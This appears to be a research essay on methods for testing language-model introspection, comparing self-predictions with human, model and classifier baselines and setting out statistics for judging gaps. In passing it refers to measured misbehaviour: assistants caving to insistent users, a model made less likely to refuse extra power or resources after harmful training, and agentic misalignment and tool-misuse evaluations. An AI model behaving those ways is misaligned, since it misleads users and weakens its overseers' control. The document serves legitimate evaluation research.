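Nisbett and Wilson argued that the two groups' reports were too similar to have come from different sources. That argument is weak for intelligence, because any two sets of reports that are both this accurate have to resemble each other:

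lowest possible correlation = 0.94 × 0.98 − √((1 − 0.94²)(1 − 0.98²)) ≈ 0.85

The argument is stronger for liking, where the two groups agreed with each other but not with the facts, because accurate introspection cannot produce a shared mistake. But each correlation covers only five factors, and with five points, two unrelated sets of numbers will correlate beyond ±0.88 about one time in twenty. The readers may therefore have been considerably more accurate about liking than the correlation of −0.31 suggests.

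It is useful to compare the mistakes that models and observers make, as well as their accuracy. If Llama and a human observer both correctly predict that Llama will give way on law questions, Llama may or may not have used self-knowledge. If both wrongly predict that it will stand firm, Llama's answer probably came from a widely held belief about assistants, though Llama could still have information about itself that it failed to use.

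Averaging can also hide self-knowledge. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader accurately reported the effect on their own judgment. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, so an observer who guessed zero would seem to know as much as the readers. Nisbett and Bellows could not check for this directly because each reader saw only one version of the file.

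In 1978, Smith and Miller reanalysed the data by comparing each reader's ratings with her own reports. According to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983), they found small but significant correlations, with readers who said that a factor had influenced them tending to give above-average ratings. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson's theory was unfalsifiable because it treated incorrect reports as failures of introspection and correct ones as lucky guesses.

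Later researchers had each person judge many cases to measure what influenced their judgments. MacCoun describes a study by Wright and Rip in which 140 high school students and their parents ranked 32 invented colleges. Each family member then rated how desirable different features of a college were and estimated the other members' ratings. People described their own preferences significantly more accurately than their relatives did. The comparison is demanding because the relatives had known the person for years and had just done the same task.

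Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite this study among several in which people predicted themselves better than observers did, and call Nisbett and Wilson's claim far too strong. But not every study found this advantage. In a study by Weiss and Brown, which MacCoun also describes, women recorded their mood and possible influences on it every day for two months. Their beliefs about what affected their mood differed a lot from what the records showed, and observers gave almost the same answers as the women.

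Having people judge many cases also creates a difficulty, which Nisbett and Ross pointed out. A person who ranks 32 colleges can notice that she keeps choosing the small ones and report this without any introspection.

Language models make both problems easier to solve. Researchers can give the same model both versions of a file in separate conversations, measure the effect, and ask the model about it in a third. The model won't remember its earlier choices unless the developer has given it a memory. Researchers should then score each model's answers against its own behaviour before averaging.

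### Asking about the right cause

Nisbett and Wilson also asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nearly all denied that position had affected their choice.

Newell and Shanks think this denial may have been correct. If shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last, they would end up with the pair on the right, even though they were judging only quality. A model that tends to choose the last option in a list could similarly deny using position and still describe its comparison of the options correctly. Researchers can more safely ask the model which option it would choose if the order were reversed, because they can check that answer without deciding what counts as the cause.

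Johansson and colleagues explain that research comparing people with observers stalled partly because nobody could say what a genuine introspective report looks like, so they studied reports they knew could not be genuine. Eighty people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. People noticed only 27.5% of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, and the researchers found very few differences in wording between these explanations and ordinary ones. A detailed and confident explanation is therefore poor evidence of introspection, at least in people, and there is little reason to trust it more in a model trained on human writing.

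### People predicting language models

The comparison can test different things depending on what human observers are shown. If people read only a description of the situation, their predictions can test whether common sense is enough to predict the model's behaviour. As with model observers, a fair comparison requires showing people whatever the model sees, such as the exact law question and the user's objection. A third group could also read transcripts of the model's past behaviour, which would make them more like the parents in Wright and Rip's study.

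Expert observers should set a baseline that is harder to beat, because they know more of what a model could recite. Someone who has never used a chatbot may assume that it always stands by a correct answer, while a safety researcher knows that many assistants abandon one under pressure. An expert may also have read the developer's published rules for the model. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar point about clinicians and stockbrokers, whose reports of how they weighed information were partly accurate. Their training had taught them which factors to use, and anyone with the same training could have given similar reports.

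But expertise may help less than expected. Nisbett and Wilson chose experiments in which they thought people would be wrong about what influenced them, and found that their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Most of the influences they expected had no effect. Researchers should therefore measure how well experts predict a model instead of assuming that they predict it well.

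*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) provides the best evidence on how people predict models. It collected 19,000 examples of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed, across 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench, another large collection of tests. People generalised in consistent ways that a language-processing program could predict.

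People's expectations did not always match the models' performance, though. More capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences. For example, a person who sees a chatbot pass a law exam may trust it with a task that looks easier but that it does unreliably.

People are a doubtful baseline for testing self-knowledge. If Llama predicts its own mistakes better than people do, the reason may simply be that people have the wrong idea of what is difficult for language models. Researchers could check this by having Qwen predict Llama's mistakes too. If Qwen predicts them as accurately as Llama does, Llama's lead over people is no evidence of self-knowledge.

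*Me, Myself, and AI* (2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark that uses a different kind of human comparison. Its more than 13,000 questions test what models know about themselves and their circumstances, including whether they can predict their own behaviour. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below a human baseline on certain tasks.

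Claude 3 Opus is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It also provides a standard for performance on the benchmark, which is different from having people predict what Claude will do. A model could score below the human baseline and still know something about itself that no observer could guess. It could also score well by reciting learned answers. Chat models did better than their base models on the benchmark but not on general knowledge, and training on dialogues about being an AI assistant could explain that.

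### A direct comparison with people

No published study seems to compare people's predictions of a model with that model's self-reports. Vafa and colleagues studied people's expectations, whereas Binder and colleagues used other models as observers, as did Blandfort and Pawar. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations help others predict it, but the predictors were also language models.

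A forum post, *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* (2026), proposes a suitable experiment but does not report having run it. In the proposed design, the model predicts its own future choices, and people who have read its past conversations predict them too. The researchers keep the predictions out of the model's later conversations so that it cannot act to fulfil them. They then put the model in the situations described and compare the accuracy of its predictions with that of the observers' predictions.

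The post also recommends reporting both accuracies and the difference between them, because equal accuracies mean little when both sides are guessing. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, people memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon". On average, this doubled the chance that they would later give a related answer, such as Tide when asked to name a detergent. Their reports of which pairs had influenced them resembled observers' guesses, but both were slightly negatively correlated with the actual effects.

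The proposal needs a few changes to isolate self-knowledge:

1. Choose behaviours on which models differ. The post asks for choices that go each way about half the time, but all models might still make the same choice on the same item.
2. Use one group of people with the same evidence as the model and another with extra transcripts. The post gives observers more history than the model has, which could hide real self-knowledge.
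3. Pay people for accuracy and stop them from consulting a chatbot, which would turn them into model observers.
4. Score individuals as well as the average of the group, since averaging cancels separate errors.
5. Show the model's self-report to a further group and measure whether their predictions improve.

The last step would be especially useful to developers, whose staff already have some idea of how a model will behave and need to know whether asking the model adds anything. An improvement would not establish privileged access, though, since careful reading of the test item could also produce it.

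The post assumes a model whose memory lasts across conversations. Researchers need such a model to test whether it can predict how it will change over time. But tendencies such as giving in to an insistent user come from training, and researchers can measure them in fresh conversations with an ordinary model.

### Classifiers that see only the input

Singh and colleagues used simple classifiers to re-examine two tests in which models predict facts about their own internal states. Other researchers had taken success on these tests as evidence of introspection.

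In the first test, devised by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B reads short sentences describing conduct, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". The researchers record its hidden states (the numbers it computes as it processes the text) and find the direction in which these vary most. They label each sentence by which end of that direction its hidden state falls towards. In a new conversation, they give Llama some sentences with their labels, and it has to predict the labels of others.

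Success doesn't necessarily show introspection, even though the labels come from Llama's internal states, because those states may vary mainly with something visible in the sentence, such as its topic or length. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier on the sentences' layer-0 representations, the fixed lists of numbers that a model assigns to words or pieces of words before it processes them in context. The classifier received the average of these lists for each sentence. Its only information about the later hidden states came from the training labels.

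With the same number of labelled examples, from 100 to 400, the classifier matched or exceeded Llama's accuracy. Tests on Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

Ji-An and colleagues also used labels based on a direction that separates ethical violations from acceptable conduct. Llama could learn these labels by judging the ethics of each sentence. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before finding the direction. The resulting direction was arbitrary, but labels based on it still reflected a real property of the hidden states. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the most common label. This shows that its earlier success depended on the meaning of the sentences. It is weaker evidence that Llama cannot read its own hidden states, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few hundred examples even with access to those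 states.

The second test, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerns conflicts between what a model has learned and what a prompt says. For example, a prompt states that George Auriol worked in London and asks where he worked, but the model has learned the correct answer, Paris. The researchers measure how strongly each answer is present in the hidden states and sort the results into three levels. The model then has to predict the level.

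Singh and colleagues gave each classifier only the layer-0 representations of two names. One classifier received the subject and the false answer (George Auriol and London), and another received the true and false answers (Paris and London). The table shows accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each level, so guessing would score 33%.

| Model and answer | Model's own predictions | Classifier with subject and false answer | Classifier with true and false answers |
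|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, learned answer | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B, false answer | 39% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B, learned answer | 45% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma-3-27B, false answer | 41% | 50% | 48% |

Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have used how common the names are, because models recall facts about common names better. A model could use the same clue without examining its hidden states.

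### Why a match removes the evidence

The classifiers predict the labels from the input as accurately as the models do. The models' success in these tests, which was supposed to require privileged access, is therefore no longer a reason to believe that they have it. This doesn't prove that they lack it, just as accurate observers did not prove that Nisbett and Bellows's readers were unable to introspect. Singh and colleagues accept this and add that a better version of either test might still require privileged access.

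The match is more convincing in the first test than in the second, where the classifiers trained on 450 examples and the models had only 30 in their prompts. With 30 examples, the classifiers might have done worse than the models. The models also start with knowledge about the names, which could make up for having fewer examples. A fair comparison would need an observer with similar knowledge, such as another language model.

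Another weakness is that the layer-0 representations come from the model under test. They contain no information about how it processed a particular sentence, but its training shaped them, and they may reflect how well it learned particular names. Repeating the test with another model's representations, or with counts of how often each name occurs in text, would show whether an observer with no access to the model's internals could do as well.

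Researchers can use the same kind of classifier to test self-reports about behaviour. They could train one on the wording of exam questions and records of when Llama gave way, then compare its predictions on new questions with Llama's predictions about itself. Llama's prompt should include the same records, so that both have the same evidence. If the classifier still predicts better, Llama's answers are not evidence of privileged access, and a developer can use the classifier to predict Llama's behaviour with less compute.

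### Imitating an internal change through the prompt

A classifier is little help when researchers alter a model's internal states directly, because the input stays the same. Singh and colleagues instead tested whether unusual input could produce the same self-report as activation injection. In their "gaslight" condition, they left the internal states alone and told the model that it was obsessed with a concept such as apples.

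Gemma-3-27B could answer only yes or no when asked whether a thought had been injected. It answered yes in 10.9% of trials with an injection, 48.5% of gaslight trials and no ordinary trials. Its answers could therefore reflect a general sense that something is odd rather than a modest ability to detect injections. However, the gaslight prompt gave it a good reason to answer yes, and the question did not let it attribute the oddness to the prompt.

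Singh and colleagues then added that option. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B reported an injected thought on 40% of injected trials and a manipulated prompt on 38%. On gaslight trials, the figures were 17% and 28%. Singh and colleagues count this as a failure to tell the two apart, and Llama was indeed unreliable at it. But it reported injections more than twice as often when they had happened. When it claimed any interference, it named injection as the cause 52% of the time on injected trials and 38% of the time on gaslight trials. That difference could be a weak sign that Llama has access to its internal states, but the results varied greatly between concepts.

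## Decide how large a gap counts as evidence

Most of the gaps between self-reports and baselines in the preceding sections are small, often a few percentage points or a few hundredths in a correlation coefficient. Chance can easily produce gaps of that size. Before arguing about what caused a gap, researchers need to know how precisely they have measured it and what the smallest gap is that would matter to them.

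### Compare the predictions item by item

The quantity to test is the difference in accuracy between the self-report and the baseline on the same items. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, which leaves:

gap = (items only the self-report gets right − items only the baseline gets right) / all items

Suppose Llama predicts its own answers to 400 questions, and Qwen, as the observer, predicts Llama's answers to the same 400. On 60 questions, only Llama is right, and on 44, only Qwen is right. The gap is 16/400, or 4 percentage points in Llama's favour.

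Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the uncertainty of a paired gap. Each item has a difference of 1 if only Llama is right, −1 if only Qwen is right, and 0 otherwise. Then:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of items)

The standard error here is 0.51/20, or about 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, so it runs from about −1 to +9 points. Llama could have a large advantage or none at all. With 1,600 items in the same proportions (240 against 176), the standard error would halve and the interval would run from about 1.5 to 6.5 points.

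Comparing only the two overall accuracies gives a less precise estimate of the gap than pairing the models' results item by item. If Llama were right on 65% of the 400 items and Qwen on 61%, the unpaired interval for the gap would run from about −3 to +11 percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it adds precision without new data.

For right-or-wrong items, the McNemar test does the same job using only the items on which the two predictors differ:

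z = (60 − 44) / √(60 + 44) ≈ 1.57

This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, but the larger sample gives 3.14. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test. The "exact" version is too cautious, with a false-positive rate under 4% in every case they tried, against a target of 5%. The simple formula above sometimes went over 5%, but never beyond 5.4%. In one of their medical examples, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The simple version gives p = 0.033 and the exact one 0.053, so researchers should choose a version before they see the results.

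When predictions are rates scored by correlation, a single condition has no score. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compute both correlations for each model-evaluation pair, take the difference, and average the differences across pairs.

### How many items are enough

A true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide for a study to detect it 80% of the time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this rule to report the smallest change in a model's behaviour that his tests could have found. The 400-item comparison could reliably find a gap of about 7 points. Turning the rule round gives the number of items:

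items needed = (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / gap)²

Finding a 4-point gap would take about 1,270 items, and finding a 2-point gap about 5,100.

A null result doesn't rule out a small gap. *Would this change your answer?* found no evidence of privileged access using roughly 1,450 questions about each model. If exactly one of the two predictors was right on about a quarter of those questions, as in the invented example, the study would have missed a true 2-point gap about two-thirds of the time.

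Repeated sampling can help when a model's responses vary. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further sampling soon stops helping because the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions the researchers happened to choose.

All these formulas assume independent items. If the 1,600 items were really 400 questions in four wordings each, the interval could be anywhere from ±2.5 to ±5 points, depending on how closely the results agree across wordings. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test where many questions share a passage. Kaplan asks each of his main questions in six wordings and computes his intervals by resampling whole questions rather than single wordings.

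Blandfort and Pawar's intervals are probably somewhat too narrow for a similar reason. Blandfort and Pawar resample the 93 usable model-evaluation pairs as if each were independent, but the pairs come from only nine evaluations and nine models, three of which appear twice with different reasoning settings. An evaluation that happens to favour the self-report would raise the result for several models at once.

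### What a larger sample leaves open

The interval of 1.5 to 6.5 points is good evidence that Llama predicts itself better than Qwen predicts it on questions of this kind, but it doesn't show why. If the cause were Qwen's weaker reading of the questions, or Llama's resemblance to itself, a test with 16,000 items would still produce a 4-point gap and would only measure it more precisely. For example, the intervals for the uplift that Mayne and colleagues measured exclude zero, but resemblance could still explain the uplift.

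In their study of grammar and word prediction, Song and colleagues corrected for similarity by fitting an equation to every pair of models A and B. In simplified form:

fit of A's answers to B's behaviour = a + b × (similarity of A and B) + c × (1 if A and B are the same model, otherwise 0)

The coefficient *c* is the same-model advantage that they looked for and did not find. The equation cannot correct for differences in reading ability, so researchers need an observer that handles the items at least as well as the target does.

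### Margins and a ladder of verdicts

A gap that is not significantly different from zero may still be large. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, recommend deciding in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then testing whether the data exclude effects of that size. In their invented trial of meditation for back pain, the two groups' improvement differs by about 2 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, and the smallest change patients notice is about 9 mm. The ordinary test finds no significant difference (p = 0.10), but that doesn't show whether the difference is too small to matter. The second test is more useful to a doctor because it rules out a difference of 9 mm or more.

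Blandfort and Pawar set their margin at a correlation of 0.05. They took one fifth of the average score of item-informed self-predictions in the tuning conditions, which was +0.25. Before scoring the test conditions, they also wrote down which conclusion each possible interval would allow:

| Verdict | 95% interval for the advantage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Entirely between −0.05 and +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.04 (invented) |
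| No advantage above the margin | Upper end below +0.05 | −0.10 to +0.03 (self against generic question) |
| Bare null | Includes zero, with an upper end of +0.05 or more | −0.12 to +0.17 (larger against smaller models) |
| Small or substantial advantage | Above zero | +0.02 to +0.09 (invented) |

The comparison between the self and generic questions falls under the second verdict. Asking about "you" is unlikely to be better than asking about assistants in general by 0.05 or more, but it could be worse by as much as 0.10, so the results don't show that the two are equivalent.

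Blandfort and Pawar compared model sizes to test whether the three larger models' self-reports, based on a description, were more accurate than the smaller models' on four text-based evaluations. They had expected to exclude an improvement of 0.05. The estimate was +0.02, but the interval reached +0.17, so they reported only that they had found no improvement. They write that six models per group give an interval of about ±0.04, but this one is closer to ±0.15. If the estimate stayed at +0.02, bringing the upper end below 0.05 would take more than twenty times as much independent data.

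The margin of 0.05 seems reasonable for item-informed answers, but it is too large for answers based on a description. Those self-reports correlate with behaviour at only +0.04, so even if all of that accuracy came from self-knowledge, it would fall below the margin.

Kaplan avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. Doing the same with the 95% interval for the self and generic result gives ±0.10. Readers can then decide whether a gap that large would matter to them, though they may be tempted to decide after seeing which answer suits them.

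### Early advantages that disappeared

Models seemed to show some self-knowledge in the tuning conditions. On two evaluations, their item-informed answers matched their own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar predicted that the same two evaluations would stand out in the test conditions, but they did not. A third finding, unrelated to self-knowledge, also failed to hold in the test conditions.

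| Finding | Tuning conditions | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-advantage on PropensityBench | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| Self-advantage on exam knowledge | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Gain from basing invented scenarios on the exact test items | +0.22 | −0.01 |

The most likely explanation is selection. The researchers singled out these two evaluations for their large advantages, and a large estimate is usually partly due to luck. Kaplan saw a milder case. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, harmful training appeared to make a model about 18 points less likely to turn down extra power or resources. When he wrote new questions for that behaviour, he measured a drop of 12 points.

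The PropensityBench result may also stem from the choice of test conditions. There were only ten, and the researchers had reserved all the cybersecurity scenarios for the test. Models might know something about their misuse of tools in other fields that does not carry over to cybersecurity.

Testing many behaviours makes such false leads more common. If a model had no self-advantage on any of nine independent evaluations, a researcher using the usual 5% threshold would still find at least one apparent advantage about 20% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can correct for this with Holm's method, which covers every comparison made, not only those reported. With nine evaluations, the strongest result would need a p-value below 0.05/9, or about 0.006.

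Few studies have enough models to reach a p-value below 0.006 on a single evaluation. Blandfort and Pawar's permutation test calculates how often a result at least as extreme as the observed one would occur if each model's difference were equally likely to favour the self-report or the baseline. With five models whose differences all favour the self-report, the p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.06, however large the differences are. Getting below 0.006 would take at least nine models, with every difference favouring the self-report.

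### Does the self-report add anything to the shared pattern?

The average gap is a blunt measure, because a model could know only the few ways in which it is unusual. Two other tests look for that knowledge directly. One is the partial correlation beyond the cross-model mean, which has this formula:

partial correlation = (r_sb − r_sm × r_mb) / √((1 − r_sm²)(1 − r_mb²))

Here r_sb is the correlation between self-report and behaviour, r_sm between self-report and the cross-model mean, and r_mb between that mean and behaviour. Suppose these are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. The shared pattern alone would make the self-report correlate with behaviour at 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. The actual correlation is 0.40, and the partial correlation is 0.14.

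Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of +0.12 for item-informed self-predictions. This is a small effect, accounting for less than 2% of the variation that the mean leaves unexplained. It was also inconsistent. The correlation was positive in 52 of 87 model-evaluation pairs, and chance alone would give about 43.

The most credible part of the result is from DiscrimEval, the test of demographic bias. The researchers had predicted a positive value, and the test conditions gave +0.15 (+0.05 to +0.26), with nine of the twelve model entries positive. Sycophancy gave a higher figure, +0.21, but they had not predicted it.

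Careful reading of the items could also produce a positive value, so researchers should compute the same partial correlation for the generic answers. If that correlation is just as high, careful reading is enough to explain the result.

A developer who already has measurements of similar models would also gain little from asking the model to predict its own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained a formula to combine item-informed self-predictions with the cross-model mean. In the tuning conditions, the combination averaged +0.56 over seven evaluations, about the same as the mean alone.

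### Does the word "you" move the answer the right way?

The other test deals with careful reading by using the generic answer as a control. For each condition, researchers calculate how far the self answer differs from the generic one, and how far the model's behaviour differs from that of its peers. Then they correlate the two:

residual test = correlation of (self answer − generic answer) with (own rate − cross-model mean)

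Suppose Llama gives in to users more often than other models on law questions and less often on physics. If Llama has information about this difference, switching the question from "a typical assistant" to "you" should raise its estimate for law relative to its estimate for physics. A flattering shift of the same size on every subject would not affect this comparison.

Blandfort and Pawar ran this test on the prompts from their wording experiment, with the situation described in the second person or the third:

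| Prompts compared | Description only | With exact items |
|---|---|---|
| Second-person description | −0.02 (−0.08 to +0.05) | −0.03 (−0.11 to +0.04) |
| Third-person description | +0.02 (−0.04 to +0.07) | +0.05 (−0.02 to +0.13) |

None of the four differs clearly from zero. In the bottom right cell, the value was +0.22 for sycophancy and −0.14 for exam knowledge, which looks more like noise than evidence that the model's self-knowledge is accurate on one subject and mistaken on the other.

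This is better evidence against self-knowledge than a tie in accuracy, but the test has two weaknesses. If a model bases its generic answer on what it would do itself, subtracting that answer also removes self-knowledge. And when a model answers 0% about itself in every condition, as many did when they saw only a description, the difference between its two answers is just the generic answer with a minus sign, so the test measures nothing about the self question. Researchers should report the result again without those models.

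### Read the gap as a likelihood ratio

A verdict such as "no significant advantage" treats all possible advantages alike, though the same data may rule out a large one and hardly bear on a small one. A likelihood ratio keeps these apart. It divides the probability of the observed gap under one hypothesis by its probability under another. If *d* is the observed gap, *g* is the true gap under the hypothesis of interest, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the ratio relative to a true gap of zero is:

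likelihood ratio = exp(g × (2d − g) / (2 × SE²))

Take an invented study with an observed gap of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.04:

| Supposed true gap | Likelihood ratio relative to zero | What a 50% starting probability becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 46% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 13% |
| 0.20 | 0.00005 | 0.005% |

Someone who expected a self-advantage of 0.20 should abandon that view. Even if they had thought it 100 times more likely than no advantage, the odds would now be about 220 to 1 against it. The same result barely changes the odds for an advantage of 0.05.

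The real comparisons can be read the same way, using rough standard errors calculated from the published intervals. For the self question against the generic one, the ratio for a true advantage of 0.05 is about 0.08, which is moderate evidence against an advantage of that size. For model size, the ratio is about 0.95 for an improvement of 0.05 and about 0.05 for an improvement of 0.20, so the null result is fairly informative about a large improvement but not a small one.

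How strongly data support the absence of an effect depends on the alternative that researchers choose. In Harms and Lakens's back-pain example, the data firmly exclude a 9 mm difference. But they favour no effect by only about 3 to 1 over a range of effects based on studies of similar therapies, partly because that range includes some very small effects.

The 1,600-item result is about 140 times more likely if the true gap is 4 points than if there is no gap. This does not establish privileged access, because similarity between a model and itself might also give Llama a 4-point lead over Qwen. If it would, the result is equally likely under both explanations, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and a reader should favor privileged access over similarity no more than before.

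### What to fix before looking at the data

It is useful to first test the method on a case with no true gap. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of his models, comparing two sets of answers from the same model each time. On his main measure, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance. A self-report study could compare two wordings of the generic question. In Blandfort and Pawar's wording experiment, two such wordings differed by more than twice the study's margin.

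Researchers should then write down the following before they score any test data:

1. **The behaviour and the held-back items.** Blandfort and Pawar also kept one whole evaluation, agentic misalignment, out of their tuning, though they disclose that an early pilot had used its scenarios.
2. **The baseline.** This includes the wording of both questions and the evidence that each predictor receives.
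3. **The main gap and its unit.** Researchers should decide whether they will resample questions, exam subjects or models, since this can change the width of the interval severalfold.
4. **The smallest gap that matters, and the sample size it requires.** A developer might choose the smallest improvement that would justify asking the model at all.
5. **The rules for dropping data.** These should depend only on measured behaviour, never on how well a prediction did. Even then they can go wrong: an early rule of Blandfort and Pawar's, meant to remove noisy measurements, also threw out reliable ones that happened to have few conditions.
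6. **Every comparison they will make, and how they will correct for the number.**
7. **The sentence they will publish for each possible result.** Blandfort and Pawar wrote replacement text for each claim that might fail, which made it harder to present a failed prediction as a partial success.
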